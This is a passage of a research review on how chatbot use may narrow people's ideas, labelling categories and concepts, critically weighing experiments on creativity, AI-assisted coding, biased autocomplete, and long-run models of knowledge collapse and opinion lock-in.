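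If the effect is real, it is hard to explain as copying, because the students did the sponge task without ChatGPT. They may have picked up a common method, such as running through the same few types of use for any object. Such a shared habit would be closer to a shared concept than a shared phrase is.

But the evidence is limited. The difference of 0.06 comes from one object and one small group of students. Ideas from the same person are not independent, so a test that counted pairs of ideas as separate observations would overstate the certainty of the result, as in the essay experiment. The comparison group worked alone all week, so five days of practice with any shared source, such as a book of examples, might have produced a similar difference.

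The headline's other claim, that creativity reverts, is also less clear-cut than it sounds. Liu and colleagues report no lasting differences in quality, but former ChatGPT users did significantly better at the 5% level on the usefulness of design solutions on day 7 and the novelty of ideas on day 30. These two results may mean little, because the study made eleven comparisons on those two days, and chance alone would produce about one such result in every two sets of eleven. Still, they make it harder to claim that only the harm persisted.

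### Experiments in which AI added variety

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found that seeing AI-generated ideas made people's ideas more varied. More than 800 volunteers in over 40 countries each thought of creative uses for a tyre, a pair of trousers, a shoe, a table and a bottle. Before answering, they saw a set of example ideas. None, a few or many of these came from ChatGPT, depending on the condition, and the researchers sometimes labelled them as AI ideas. The rest came from earlier participants in the same condition, so each group's ideas influenced the people who came after.

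When people saw many AI examples, the ideas in their group became more different from one another, and this diversity also grew faster as the experiment went on. The individual ideas were no more creative, according to a program trained to imitate human ratings of originality. Seeing only a few AI examples made no difference. In most other experiments, AI raised the quality of individual ideas and reduced their variety.

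One possible reason is that these volunteers only read AI ideas and had to write their own, while Agarwal's writers could insert the model's words by pressing a single key. This can't be the whole explanation, because Doshi and Hauser's writers also read AI ideas before writing, and their stories grew more alike.

A better explanation lies in the comparison group. Unassisted people work alone in most experiments, but in this one they saw other participants' ideas, and people who build on one another's ideas can also get stuck on a few themes. ChatGPT's ideas came from outside the group and may have interrupted this process. Ashkinaze and colleagues' result would then show that reading a mixture of human and AI ideas leads to more variety than reading human ideas alone. AI could still reduce variety among people who would otherwise have worked independently. Both situations are common. When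 deciding what "fairness" should mean in a hiring policy, one person might ask a chatbot as well as three colleagues, while another might ask it about a question they would otherwise have worked out alone.

Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, provide a different kind of counterexample, because they tried to teach people new concepts. They worked with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They used its internal representations to extract concepts that human play did not seem to contain, then chose positions that illustrated each one. Four leading grandmasters studied these positions together with AlphaZero's moves, and all four got better at solving positions of the same kind.

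Here, an AI system appears to have added to the concepts available to people. If all four players now use the same new concept, they have also become more alike in that respect. The range of human concepts can therefore grow while the differences between individuals shrink, and a similarity score would measure only the shrinking differences.

The example does not transfer easily to chatbots. AlphaZero could develop concepts that people lacked because it had not learned from people, whereas an LLM learns mainly from what people have written. A chess concept can also be tested independently, because a player who uses it should win more often, but there is no such test for a concept of privacy. The study involved four exceptional players, so it shows that this kind of teaching is possible but not how often it would work.

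### Reframing a problem

Designers often try to redefine a problem before they solve it, so their work is closer to forming concepts than most brainstorming is. In a standard example, office workers complain that the lifts are slow. A designer who sees the problem as boredom while waiting can improve the waiting area instead of speeding up the lifts.

Shin and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o helps people reframe problems. They analysed the work of 280 people with design experience, each of whom worked on one of three problems. In one, a growing office could no longer agree on where to have lunch together. Some participants worked alone. Others received finished frames from the model, followed a nine-step method with its help, or talked to ChatGPT however they liked. Everyone answered in the same format, stating the original problem, another problem to treat it as, and the kind of solution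 that follows. One participant treated the choice of lunch spot as a problem of turning group decisions into a game.

Fifteen participants who had shown a good understanding of reframing then rated the resulting frames without knowing which method had produced them. The frames made with the model were no more novel or useful than those made without it, however people had used it. Of the 218 people who had used the model, 93 reported difficulty building on its ideas, most often because the ideas were not novel.

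The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, so the experiment rules out a large benefit, but it could have missed a gain as small as the 0.27 in the meta-analysis.

Shin and colleagues also conclude that the model widened the gap between experts and novices. Among people who used it, experts' frames were about 13% more novel than novices', while among people who worked alone the difference was not statistically significant. But only 18 experts worked alone, compared with 61 who used the model, so a gap of the same size could easily have been non-significant. To show that the model widened the gap, the researchers would have had to test the difference between the two gaps.

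They rated each frame separately and did not measure how similar the frames were as a set. As the library example shows, the average can stay the same whether the set narrows, widens or doesn't change. Someone could still check whether the frames grew more alike by sorting all 280 by the problem each participant chose to solve.

### From ideas to concepts

Participants in the experiments on stories, essays and product ideas did not have to decide which cases a word applies to, so those experiments did not measure concepts in the sense used here. The chess experiment came closest, because the players had to apply what they had learned to particular positions, but it tested whether they acquired a concept, not whether their concepts grew more alike.

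There are reasons to expect similar effects on concepts. Sourati and colleagues argue that differences in expression reflect deeper differences in thinking. They also cite psychological models in which a person's surroundings provide cues that determine which memories and ideas come to mind. If millions of people receive the same cue when they ask what "fairness" means, many of them may think of the same examples and build their understanding around them. The students whose ideas about the sponge were similar a month later fit this account, but there were few of them.

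The tasks also have different aims. Someone looking for a creative use for a tyre tries to avoid the obvious answer, while someone who asks what a word means usually wants to be understood and may be glad to use the word as others do. Experiments on creativity could therefore underestimate how readily people accept a chatbot's definition.

Other differences, however, suggest that AI tools may influence people's concepts less than their product ideas. Few people have a product idea ready when an experimenter asks for one, so the first suggestion can strongly influence them. But most adults have used the word "privacy" for years and have opinions about particular cases. They may copy a chatbot's definition into a report and still judge those cases as before.

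Convergence is also more useful in concepts than in product ideas. Four identical product ideas give a team no more to work with than one, but colleagues who classify interviews in the same way can combine their results.

A direct test could adapt Marti and colleagues' similarity task to a word like "privacy". Participants would see pairs of cases, such as an employer's log of keystrokes and a neighbour's security camera, and choose the clearer loss of privacy in each pair. Some would then discuss privacy with a chatbot, and all participants would repeat the task without the chatbot, once immediately and once a month later.

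The test would need two comparison groups, one that reads an encyclopaedia article and one whose members discuss privacy with another participant. The second is needed because conversation between people also produces convergence. In experiments that Xie and Alanwar review, partners who repeatedly describe the same abstract figure to each other soon settle on a short shared name for it. However, different pairs can settle on different usages, while everyone who consults the same chatbot may settle on the same one.

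The result would be a difference between two changes:

effect = (C₁ − C₀) − (E₁ − E₀)

where C₀ and C₁ are the probabilities that two people in the chatbot group share a concept before and after, and E₀ and E₁ are the same probabilities for the group that read the encyclopaedia. Suppose the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.45 with the chatbot and from 0.30 to 0.38 with the article. The chatbot group's concepts have converged by 15 percentage points, but only 7 of these go beyond what the article achieved. To judge whether 7 points could be due to chance, the researchers would need to treat people, and not pairs of people, as the independent observations.

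Participants should also write down a definition each time. If their definitions became more alike while their judgments about the cases stayed as varied as before, they would have adopted the chatbot's wording but kept their own concepts. Researchers who measured only the similarity of the definitions would count this as homogenisation.

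## Experiments on whether people take over a model's categories and framing

When a person asks a chatbot whether something counts as a loss of privacy and accepts its answer, she lets that answer determine what the term covers, at least in that case. Researchers who sort interviews into categories make hundreds of such judgments and record every one, so several experiments have used this work to test how far people follow a model.

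### Readers who see a model's labels

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 paid online workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main experiment used 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination held in New York in 2022. Community workers had written a *codebook*, a list of categories with definitions, for these conversations. Its 20 labels included "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Basing decisions on data". Five people read each quote and ticked every label that applied, and a label counted as the crowd's choice if at least three ticked it.

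One group worked without help. Three other groups saw the labels GPT-4 had chosen for the quote, shown as a line of text, as the same line with a note that the labels came from AI, or as highlighting on the answer options.

The unassisted crowd chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, the crowd chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The share of these labels that all five readers chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%. Telling people that the labels came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them.

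The majority vote makes the effect on each reader look larger than it was. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five readers independently has a 45% chance of choosing a label. A majority will choose it about 41% of the time. If the model's suggestion raises each reader's chance to 70%, a majority will choose it about 84% of the time, roughly twice as often.

Readers took between 66 and 79 seconds per quote with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 seconds without them, although Schroeder and colleagues had expected the suggestions to save time. Assisted readers also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the delay. They felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but their answers to hidden test questions showed no significant change in understanding. These questions used quotes on which nearly everyone had agreed in a trial, so they would reveal whether a reader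 was careless but not whether the reader had adopted a slightly different concept.

The suggestions also changed how common some themes appeared to be in the conversations. Without help, the crowd found "Basing decisions on data" in four quotes, making it the rarest of the three personal motives in the codebook. When the crowd saw GPT-4's labels as text, it found the motive in 19 quotes, which tied it for second place. A health department that relied on the assisted labels could conclude that statistics matter far more to New Yorkers than the unassisted labels suggested.

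### How a model's score can rise when the model stays the same

Research teams often test a model by comparing its labels with people's. The test becomes circular if those people have seen the model's labels first. An invented example with 100 quotes and a single label, "trust", shows how.

First, readers work alone. They apply the label to 20 quotes and the model applies it to 30, with 12 quotes in common. A standard score for such comparisons is F1, which is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they share nothing:

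F1 = 2 × (quotes in both sets) / (readers' quotes + model's quotes)

Here it is 2 × 12 / (20 + 30), or 0.48.

Next, a similar group of readers sees the model's labels before deciding. The model labelled 18 quotes that the first readers did not, and the new readers accept the label for 11 of them. The first readers labelled 8 quotes that the model did not, and the new readers leave out 3 of these because no suggestion draws attention to them. In total, the new readers label 28 quotes, 23 of which the model also labelled.

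The team now treats these 28 quotes as the correct answers and rescores the model. The model's new score is 2 × 23 / (28 + 30), or 0.79, although its 30 labels have not changed.

Because of this score, the team has the model label another 10,000 quotes without any readers. The model applies the label "trust" to about 3,000 of them, whereas unassisted readers would have applied it to about 2,000. If developers then train a new model on the assisted labels, it learns the old model's use of "trust" as if it were the readers' own.

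The real scores rose by about as much. GPT-4's average F1 over the 20 labels was 0.47 against the unassisted crowd and 0.79 against readers who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1, an open model, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's largest increase was on "Health Education & Support", from 0.20 to 0.76. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the model's concept of this category may have differed from the crowd's, and that assisted readers moved towards the model's concept.

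They also warn that agreement between readers rises when everyone has seen the same suggestions, whether or not the suggestions are any good. This can mislead social scientists, who usually take agreement as evidence that a set of labels is reliable.

The low starting scores could reflect errors by the models or inconsistency among the readers. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (0.62) than either agreed with the crowd, so they may have shared a reading that most people would reject. But the readers also disagreed a good deal among themselves, and any model scores badly against an inconsistent standard. Readers new to a codebook with 20 labels can easily overlook one that applies, and a suggestion may simply remind them of it. The community workers who wrote the codebook had also labelled quotes from these conversations. Comparing both crowds with those labels would help to show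 whether GPT-4 drew readers towards the intended categories or away from them.

### Experts who build categories from texts

The readers in New York received a finished list of categories, but policy analysts and social scientists often have to draw up the list themselves, so a model can influence the concepts as well as how people apply them.

In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four experts in international policy analysed hour-long interviews about AI policy in India. GPT-4 first proposed 22 topics with definitions, based on four interviews. All four experts received the interviews, and two also received GPT-4's list. Each expert then wrote a list of topics and definitions.

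The experts who had the model's list mostly merged or deleted its topics and added few of their own. They also kept many of its definitions. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that people adopt definitions written by AI, but Choi and colleagues did not ask anyone to compare the model's definitions with an expert's or a dictionary's. A direct test could offer people all three without saying who wrote which, and then have them sort new cases.

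The assisted pair ended with 12 topics and the unassisted pair with 27, but these totals exaggerate the difference. Working individually, the unassisted experts had found 14 and 21 topics, and the assisted experts 14 and 12. The unassisted pair then kept every topic either had found, while the assisted pair cut their combined list from 20 different topics to 12.

The four experts eventually agreed on a joint list of 20 topics. Five of these had no counterpart in the model's list and came from the pair who had worked without the model. One of the five, "Policing & Surveillance", covered only about 6% of the first four interviews, but the experts strongly defended it. If all four had started from the model's list, these five topics might never have come up.

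In the second stage, each expert applied the joint list to two new interviews, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. Their average agreement with the model, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa), was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. Unlike the readers in New York, the experts also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions, excluding one expert who was interrupted.

Individual experts varied widely around that average. One expert's agreement with the model rose from 0.29 to 0.84, while another's rose only from 0.60 to 0.62. Each expert's two interviews were different, so some of this variation may come from the texts. Choi and colleagues report a very small p-value, but they calculated it using paragraphs as the units, and it can't make up for having only four people.

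### When partners share a source

Experts who start from the same list are likely to end up with similar categories. *CoAIcoder* (Gao, Choo and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence about why. In the study, 32 pairs of beginners invented short labels, called codes, for passages in mock job interviews. The study's tool was a small classifier, much simpler than an LLM, that learned from the codes people typed in and suggested them for new passages.

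In some pairs, each partner had a separate classifier and saw only their own earlier codes. Other pairs shared a classifier, so each partner received the other's codes as suggestions. These partners believed the suggestions came from AI until the researchers told them otherwise. After coding two interviews, the partners in each pair met to agree on a codebook.

| Condition (8 pairs each) | Different codes before discussion | Agreement before discussion (kappa) | Different codes after discussion |
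|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 14.9 | 0.16 | 6.0 |
| Separate classifiers | 14.0 | 0.16 | 7.9 |
| Shared classifier, one partner after the other | 9.9 | 0.31 | 8.0 |
| Shared classifier, both at once | 10.5 | 0.29 | 6.1 |

Partners with separate classifiers produced almost as many codes as partners with no AI. When both partners got suggestions from the same source, their codes were less varied and they agreed more early on. An LLM consulted by a whole research team is also a shared source, although its suggestions come from its training rather than from a colleague.

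Discussion then reduced variety in every condition, most of all among pairs who had worked without AI, and the remaining differences between conditions were not statistically significant. The shared classifier seems to have led partners to agree earlier on some things they would have agreed on anyway. But with eight pairs per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a lasting difference.

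Early agreement may still be worth less than agreement after a discussion. Partners who argue over whether a passage shows "leadership" or "initiative" have to explain what they mean, but someone who accepts a suggestion doesn't. One participant said that a high confidence score made her inclined to include codes she might not otherwise have used. *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant* (Puranik, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the risk that Gao and colleagues found "shallow agreement".

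### Coders who overruled the model

Nyaaba, Min and colleagues (2026) report an apparently opposite result in *Human–AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis*. Three experienced researchers used a customised version of ChatGPT to analyse interviews about teacher education in Ghana. The tool extracted phrases from the interviews, turned them into codes and grouped the codes into themes, while the researchers revised its work at each stage. They made 15, 15 and 8 substantive changes or comments.

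With some of these changes, the coders rejected the model's concept outright. The model had proposed the category "Professional (dis)engagement" for a lecturer who was under strain but still working. One coder thought "disengagement" implied that the lecturer had given up, so he replaced the category with "Professional challenges". Another coder found the model's language too neutral and changed "time and effort" to "emotional labor and professional strain". All three coders said they followed their own judgment whenever they disagreed with the model.

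This is good evidence that experienced researchers can treat a model's categories as provisional, but it doesn't show how much the model influenced them, because nobody coded the interviews without the tool and the task required participants to revise its output. Ten of the first coder's 15 actions were comments. One passage calls a coder "Emmanuel", the first name of one of the paper's authors, so the coders may have included someone with a stake in the study.

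Counting revisions can also miss a framing that remains after the text is edited. The model described in-service training as "a compensatory mechanism for underqualified staff". A coder changed "underqualified" to "underprepared" and added that training was a stopgap, but kept the idea of a compensatory mechanism. Without a comparison group, there is no way to know whether he would have described training that way on his own.

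If Schroeder and colleagues had only counted refusals, the New York results would also look like resistance, because at least one of the five assisted readers declined the suggestion for roughly two thirds of GPT-4's labels. They could detect the model's influence because another crowd had labelled the same quotes without help. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies may therefore come from differences in what they measured.

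Expertise probably explains only part of the difference, since Choi's policy experts also moved towards the model. Specific knowledge may matter more than general experience. The coders who analysed the Ghanaian interviews knew the country's education system and could recognise when a category misdescribed it. Schroeder and colleagues similarly expect that people with a relationship to the community might resist suggestions more than online workers do.

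The stakes also differ, because an online worker labels 20 quotes and never sees the results, whereas a researcher may have to defend her categories to colleagues under her own name. When Puranik and colleagues interviewed 16 qualitative researchers, most still preferred to code without AI. They were reluctant to let it decide what the data meant, and many disliked the idea of a tool that checks their work because it made the analysis feel less their own. These are stated preferences, however, and may not match what researchers do. Choi's experts also worried about bias and over-reliance before they followed the AI's suggestions.

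The order of work may matter too. Choi's assisted experts saw the model's topics before they had any of their own. They questioned its broad labels at first but grew more comfortable with them. One of Gao's participants wrote a code first and then checked whether the suggestion was better. The coders in Nyaaba's study saw the model's codes first and still made many changes, so starting from its output doesn't rule out criticism. None of these experiments varied expertise, stakes and order separately, and with three or four experts in a study, differences between individuals could explain much of the study's results.

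### Biased autocomplete

Labelling experiments show whether people apply a category as a model does, but a model can also influence how people think about the question itself. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2026) tested this in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether schools should use standardised tests or whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to favour one side.

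In a survey after the task, the attitudes of people who had used the assistant moved towards its position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. According to the earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, most participants did not realise this shift had happened.

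The researchers also told some participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote. Neither message prevented the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The messages "failed to significantly reduce" it, according to the paper, as quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*. They may have had a small benefit that the experiments couldn't detect, but this is a poor result for messages modelled on those in real AI products.

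The reason suggestions have this effect is less certain. According to Digital Watch, the researchers think that people in effect write the biased view themselves, which other research has found can change attitudes. It also reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than arguments written in advance, so the information in them is unlikely to be the whole cause. But attitudes also shifted among people who accepted none of the suggested text. They may have absorbed the suggestions by reading them, or expressed a similar view in their own words.

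The study is about attitudes rather than concepts, since a person can change her mind about whether prisoners should vote without changing what she means by "prisoner" or "vote". Because the assistant was deliberately biased, the results show how easily people can be influenced, not how often ordinary tools influence them. An ordinary chatbot could still have a comparable effect, even if nobody intended it, by always completing "Privacy means…" with a definition based on control over personal information.

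### Reasonable updating and deference

People often have good reason to change their minds after reading a model's suggestion, which may point to a passage they missed or supply an argument they hadn't considered. They defer when they adopt the model's answer because the model gave it. Agreement with the model rises in both cases, so researchers can't tell them apart from that rise alone.

Recording people's first answers helps a little. Suppose a reader rates an article's bias at 2 out of 6, then sees that a model rated it 5 and changes her rating to 4. The weight she gave the model is

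w = (final − first) / (model's − first) = (4 − 2) / (5 − 2)

or about 0.67. If she and the model were equally accurate and made independent errors, a weight of 0.5 would be sensible. A higher weight would make sense if the model were known to be better. This works for questions with a correct answer, where researchers can also plant mistakes among the suggestions. Readers who check what they are told should accept the sound suggestions much more often than the planted mistakes.

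When a concept is contested, nobody can say which of a model's suggestions are mistakes, so researchers could instead show everyone the same case and randomly vary which of two defensible readings the model recommends. Suppose the case is a keystroke log, and 80% of people call it a loss of privacy when the model says it is, compared with 35% when the model says it isn't. Since everyone judged the same log, the difference of 45 percentage points comes from the model.

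Even this invented result would not prove deference, since each group heard arguments for only one side and may have found them convincing. Researchers should therefore show a third group both sets of arguments with no recommendation. They could also tell the first two groups that the model had given other people the opposite answer. People who had relied on the model's authority would then lose their reason for agreeing with it, but people persuaded by the arguments could still defend their view.

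Experiments can also vary the stated source of the suggestions to test whether people trust AI in particular. In the New York experiment, the crowd followed the suggestions about as closely whether or not a note said they came from AI. The readers may have guessed the source without the note, or they may have followed the suggestions simply because the suggestions were there.

To show that someone has taken over a model's concept, researchers would have to take the model away and give that person new cases. Choi's experiment included a very small test of this kind. Two of the experts labelled one interview with suggestions and then another without them, while the other two worked in the reverse order. On the interviews without suggestions, average agreement with GPT-4 was a kappa of 0.44 for the first pair and 0.43 for the second. The comparison is weak because the pairs read different interviews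 and had different experience of the model from the first stage, but it gives no sign that experts who had just followed the model's labels went on labelling as it did.

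## Long-run models and observations of conversation, speech and science

Most experiments on chatbot users last a single session, and even the study of Chinese students who lost access to ChatGPT ended after about a month. Concepts usually change over years, as people learn words from one another and new speakers replace old ones. To study this slower change, some researchers write down rules for how people learn from a model and work out the long-run results. Others look for changes in speech, chat logs and research since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

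### How a minority reading disappears

In the invented example of a word with two senses, the less common sense became rarer because a model always gave the other one. A faster version of the example also starts with 40% of people holding the minority sense, but in each round a tenth of the population asks the model and adopts its answer. After ten rounds, the minority's share is 0.40 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 14%.

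This result depends on the assumptions that nobody comes to the minority reading from elsewhere and that the model never offers it. Relaxing either assumption stops the decline.

| What happens in each round | Minority share after ten rounds | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| The model always gives the majority reading | 14% | 0% |
| The model does the same, but 2% of majority holders pick up the minority reading elsewhere | 23% | 17% |
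| The model gives the minority reading in one answer out of ten | 20% | 10% |
| The model gives each reading as often as people hold it | 40% | 40% |

When new people keep adopting the minority reading because of books, friends or their own experience, its share settles where gains and losses balance. Here that happens at one sixth of the population, because losing a tenth of that sixth is offset by gaining 2% of the other five sixths.

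When the model sometimes gives the minority reading, the population drifts towards the model's mixture of answers, whatever mixture the population started with. Measuring the variety of models' answers therefore matters in the long run, even if few people ask the model in any one round.

If a model gives each reading in proportion to its usage, the share of people who hold each reading stays the same on average. Each round, an average of 2.4% of the population gives up the minority reading and another 2.4% takes it up. In a small community, however, chance could eliminate one reading, and the model would then never produce it again.

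*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines a standard of this kind. If a user asks for a list, each item should appear with a probability proportional to some weight, such as the number of people who speak a language. Peterson had two small models list twenty languages 100 times each. Italian, with about 68 million speakers, came up 508 times, while sign languages, with about 72 million users, came up once. The right weight depends on the purpose, because a historian may want languages that no longer have speakers.

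### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

In the invented calculation, people passively accept what they hear. Peterson asks whether a population could protect itself if people chose their sources sensibly. He represents the truth as a fixed curve, with common ideas in its large centre and rare ones in its long tails, and calls this simply a metaphor.

In each round, each of 25 people can pay for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI-generated sample, or do neither. The AI samples only within 0.75 standard deviations of the curve's average. The 100 most recent samples make up the public's estimate of the truth. A person earns more the further her sample moves that estimate towards the truth, so samples from neglected tails become valuable. People don't know in advance what a sample will be worth, but they learn from the rewards of earlier rounds.

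Peterson measures how far the public's estimate *p* lies from the truth *q* by the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √(½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx)

The distance is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. After nine generations, it was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. Peterson describes the last two results as 2.3 and 3.2 times further from the truth than the first. The first ratio fits these distances, but the second doesn't, because 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

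The size of the effect depends heavily on how much the AI leaves out. At Peterson's default setting, the AI leaves out knowledge more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is about 45% of an ordinary bell curve. When he widened the range to two standard deviations, which would leave out only about 5% of a bell curve, the AI's effect was minimal.

The collapse also requires turnover between generations. Every ten rounds in the default version, newcomers treat the public's current estimate as the whole truth, and the AI's limits shrink accordingly. If everyone relied on the AI, one cut at 0.75 standard deviations would reduce the spread of a bell curve to about 42% of the original, and a second such cut would reduce it to about 17%. Without turnover, the public loses some of the ideas outside the AI's range, but the loss doesn't grow over time. Peterson suggests that the generations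 need not be human. A person who reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on AI-edited pages is already several steps from the original.

When people in Peterson's model quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable, they pay for it, which partly offsets the effect of cheap AI. Concepts may lack this defence, because someone who keeps an unusual account of privacy in use earns nothing when it later helps others describe a new kind of surveillance. A contested concept also has no true curve, so "distance from the truth" has no clear meaning there. The incentive to rely on AI does carry over, since a chatbot gives the usual account of a word in seconds, while finding the rival accounts may take an afternoon in a library.

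Other models concern the effort people put into learning. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. A person who works out a problem herself learns about her own case and adds a little to general knowledge. If people stop making this effort because AI makes it seem unnecessary, they also stop adding to general knowledge. According to the Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a society's general knowledge could gradually vanish.

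*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the risk is real but objects that the result depends on how strongly people cut back their own learning as AI improves, which the original paper did not measure. It also questions the assumptions that AI cannot create general knowledge and that the categories of knowledge never change. The objection about fixed categories is especially relevant to concepts, because people respond to new situations partly by inventing new categories.

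A simulation by Collins and colleagues, described in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), suggests a possible remedy. They studied Rogers' paradox, the result that easy copying need not leave a population any better off than if everyone learned alone. Copiers save effort but also pass on outdated information. The paradox remained when an AI system that tracked the population's average was added, but disappeared when people whose copied answer had failed could override the AI and learn for themselves. For a concept, failure might mean that a borrowed definition misses something its user cares about. An employee who has adopted the control account of privacy may realise that it cannot explain what bothers her about the keystroke log. But she has to notice the gap, and a definition that shapes what she notices could hide it from her.

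### The lock-in hypothesis

Critics who fear ambiguity collapse expect early interpretations of a term to become hard to revisit. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of how a whole population could become stuck. In its version of the feedback loop between models and users, each side counts its own opinion, repeated back by the other, as independent support.

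In their formal model, *N* − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy measurements of it and consults the AI, which combines everyone's current estimates and broadcasts the result. People don't talk to one another. The AI weights each person's reported confidence by λ₁, and each person weights the AI's by λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own.

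Someone who tells the AI her opinion and then hears it back as part of the AI's answer counts her own evidence twice. The AI learns her increased confidence and passes it on to everyone else. Qiu and colleagues prove that the population becomes permanently confident in a wrong number if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

and finds the right one otherwise. The formula describes one trip around the loop. Of each unit of confidence the AI broadcasts, every person takes on λ₂ units, and the AI takes back λ₁ times that amount from each of the *N* − 1 people. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, each trip multiplies the confidence by 4. Fresh measurements add evidence at only a steady rate, so they can never catch up with the echo of the errors people made at the start.

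Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak because, with 100 people, both weights need only exceed 0.1. But this holds only if the AI adds up the confidence of all its users. If it averaged their reports instead, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and abilities that models acquire independently of people also work against lock-in. Nobody has measured either weight for real chatbots and their users.

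The theorem also concerns an error about a number that has a correct value. "Privacy" has more than one defensible reading, and the error would be for the population to become certain that only one was defensible. The same double counting could cause this, because people would take a model's agreement as confirmation without knowing that the model had learned the reading from people like them.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in ordinary language. They gave 100 agents, all run by the small model GPT-4.1-Nano, opinions taken from a Reddit forum on subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that was presented to them as an expert but was actually the same model summarising their own statements. On all four subjects, the agents' opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at around 0.1 or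 0.9.

The simulation shows that a group can converge without receiving any new information. It is weaker evidence about human groups, because a hundred copies of one model are much more alike than a hundred people. Murthy and colleagues found that most models cannot reproduce the variety of human concepts even when researchers ask them to play different people. The agents also had instructions about how far to trust the authority, and they had no friends, books or experiences that might have changed their views.

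### A test on chat logs

Qiu and colleagues looked for the feedback loop in WildChat, a collection of real conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year through another website. They removed messages that seemed to come from automated programs. With the help of language models, they extracted about 5.4 million "concepts" from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, from general themes to specific ones. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

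They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. Rearranged, their formula is

D = 1 − log(E[1/s]) / log|T|

where |T| is the number of items in the tree, *s* is the share of the tree in the smallest branch that contains both concepts, and E is the average over all pairs. In a tree of a million items, pairs that always met in a branch holding a thousandth of the tree would give a score of 0.5. Identical concepts give 0 and unrelated ones give 1.

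Over the whole period, diversity among the value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to use the models in more varied ways, which would counteract any narrowing.

They also examined three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If newer versions repeat users' own ideas to them, diversity should start to fall faster, or rise more slowly, at each switch. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend would suggest that the switch caused it. The trend in the main measure bent downwards at all three dates. Results on the other measures were mostly similar, with some exceptions for the last version of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between individuals, all six measures pointed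 downwards, but only two were statistically significant at the 5% level.

This is suggestive evidence that new versions affected what people wrote about, but much weaker evidence for a feedback loop, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides being trained on data from more recent users. If it discussed one political subject more readily, or another less readily, the range of subjects in people's messages could change without the model repeating users' beliefs back to them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge they aren't certain why the drops occurred and recommend randomised experiments.

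They report a loss of "conceptual diversity", but they measured something closer to diversity of topics. A person who writes about abortion on Monday and immigration on Tuesday counts as more diverse than one who writes about abortion twice. Two people who both write about fairness count as similar, even if they would never agree on what is fair.

### Words in unscripted speech

Changes in vocabulary are easier to trace to a cause. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". Written text containing these words may have been pasted from ChatGPT, so they studied podcasts instead, and have since extended their data to April 2026. A program they trained on human judgments removed episodes that sounded scripted, leaving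 824,634 episodes with 737,083 hours of conversation.

To find the words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, the researchers had OpenAI's models edit texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. They scored each word by how much more often it appeared in the edited versions than in the originals. "Delve" ranked at or near the top for the early models.

A rise in "delve" after November 2022 could still have other causes, such as a general trend towards more formal speech. To account for this, Yakura and colleagues used the *synthetic control* method. For each word, they built a weighted mixture of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, chosen so that the mixture's frequency tracked the word's before ChatGPT's release. The mixture's frequency after the release estimates how often people would have said the word without ChatGPT. The researchers excluded close synonyms because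 ChatGPT might have affected those too.

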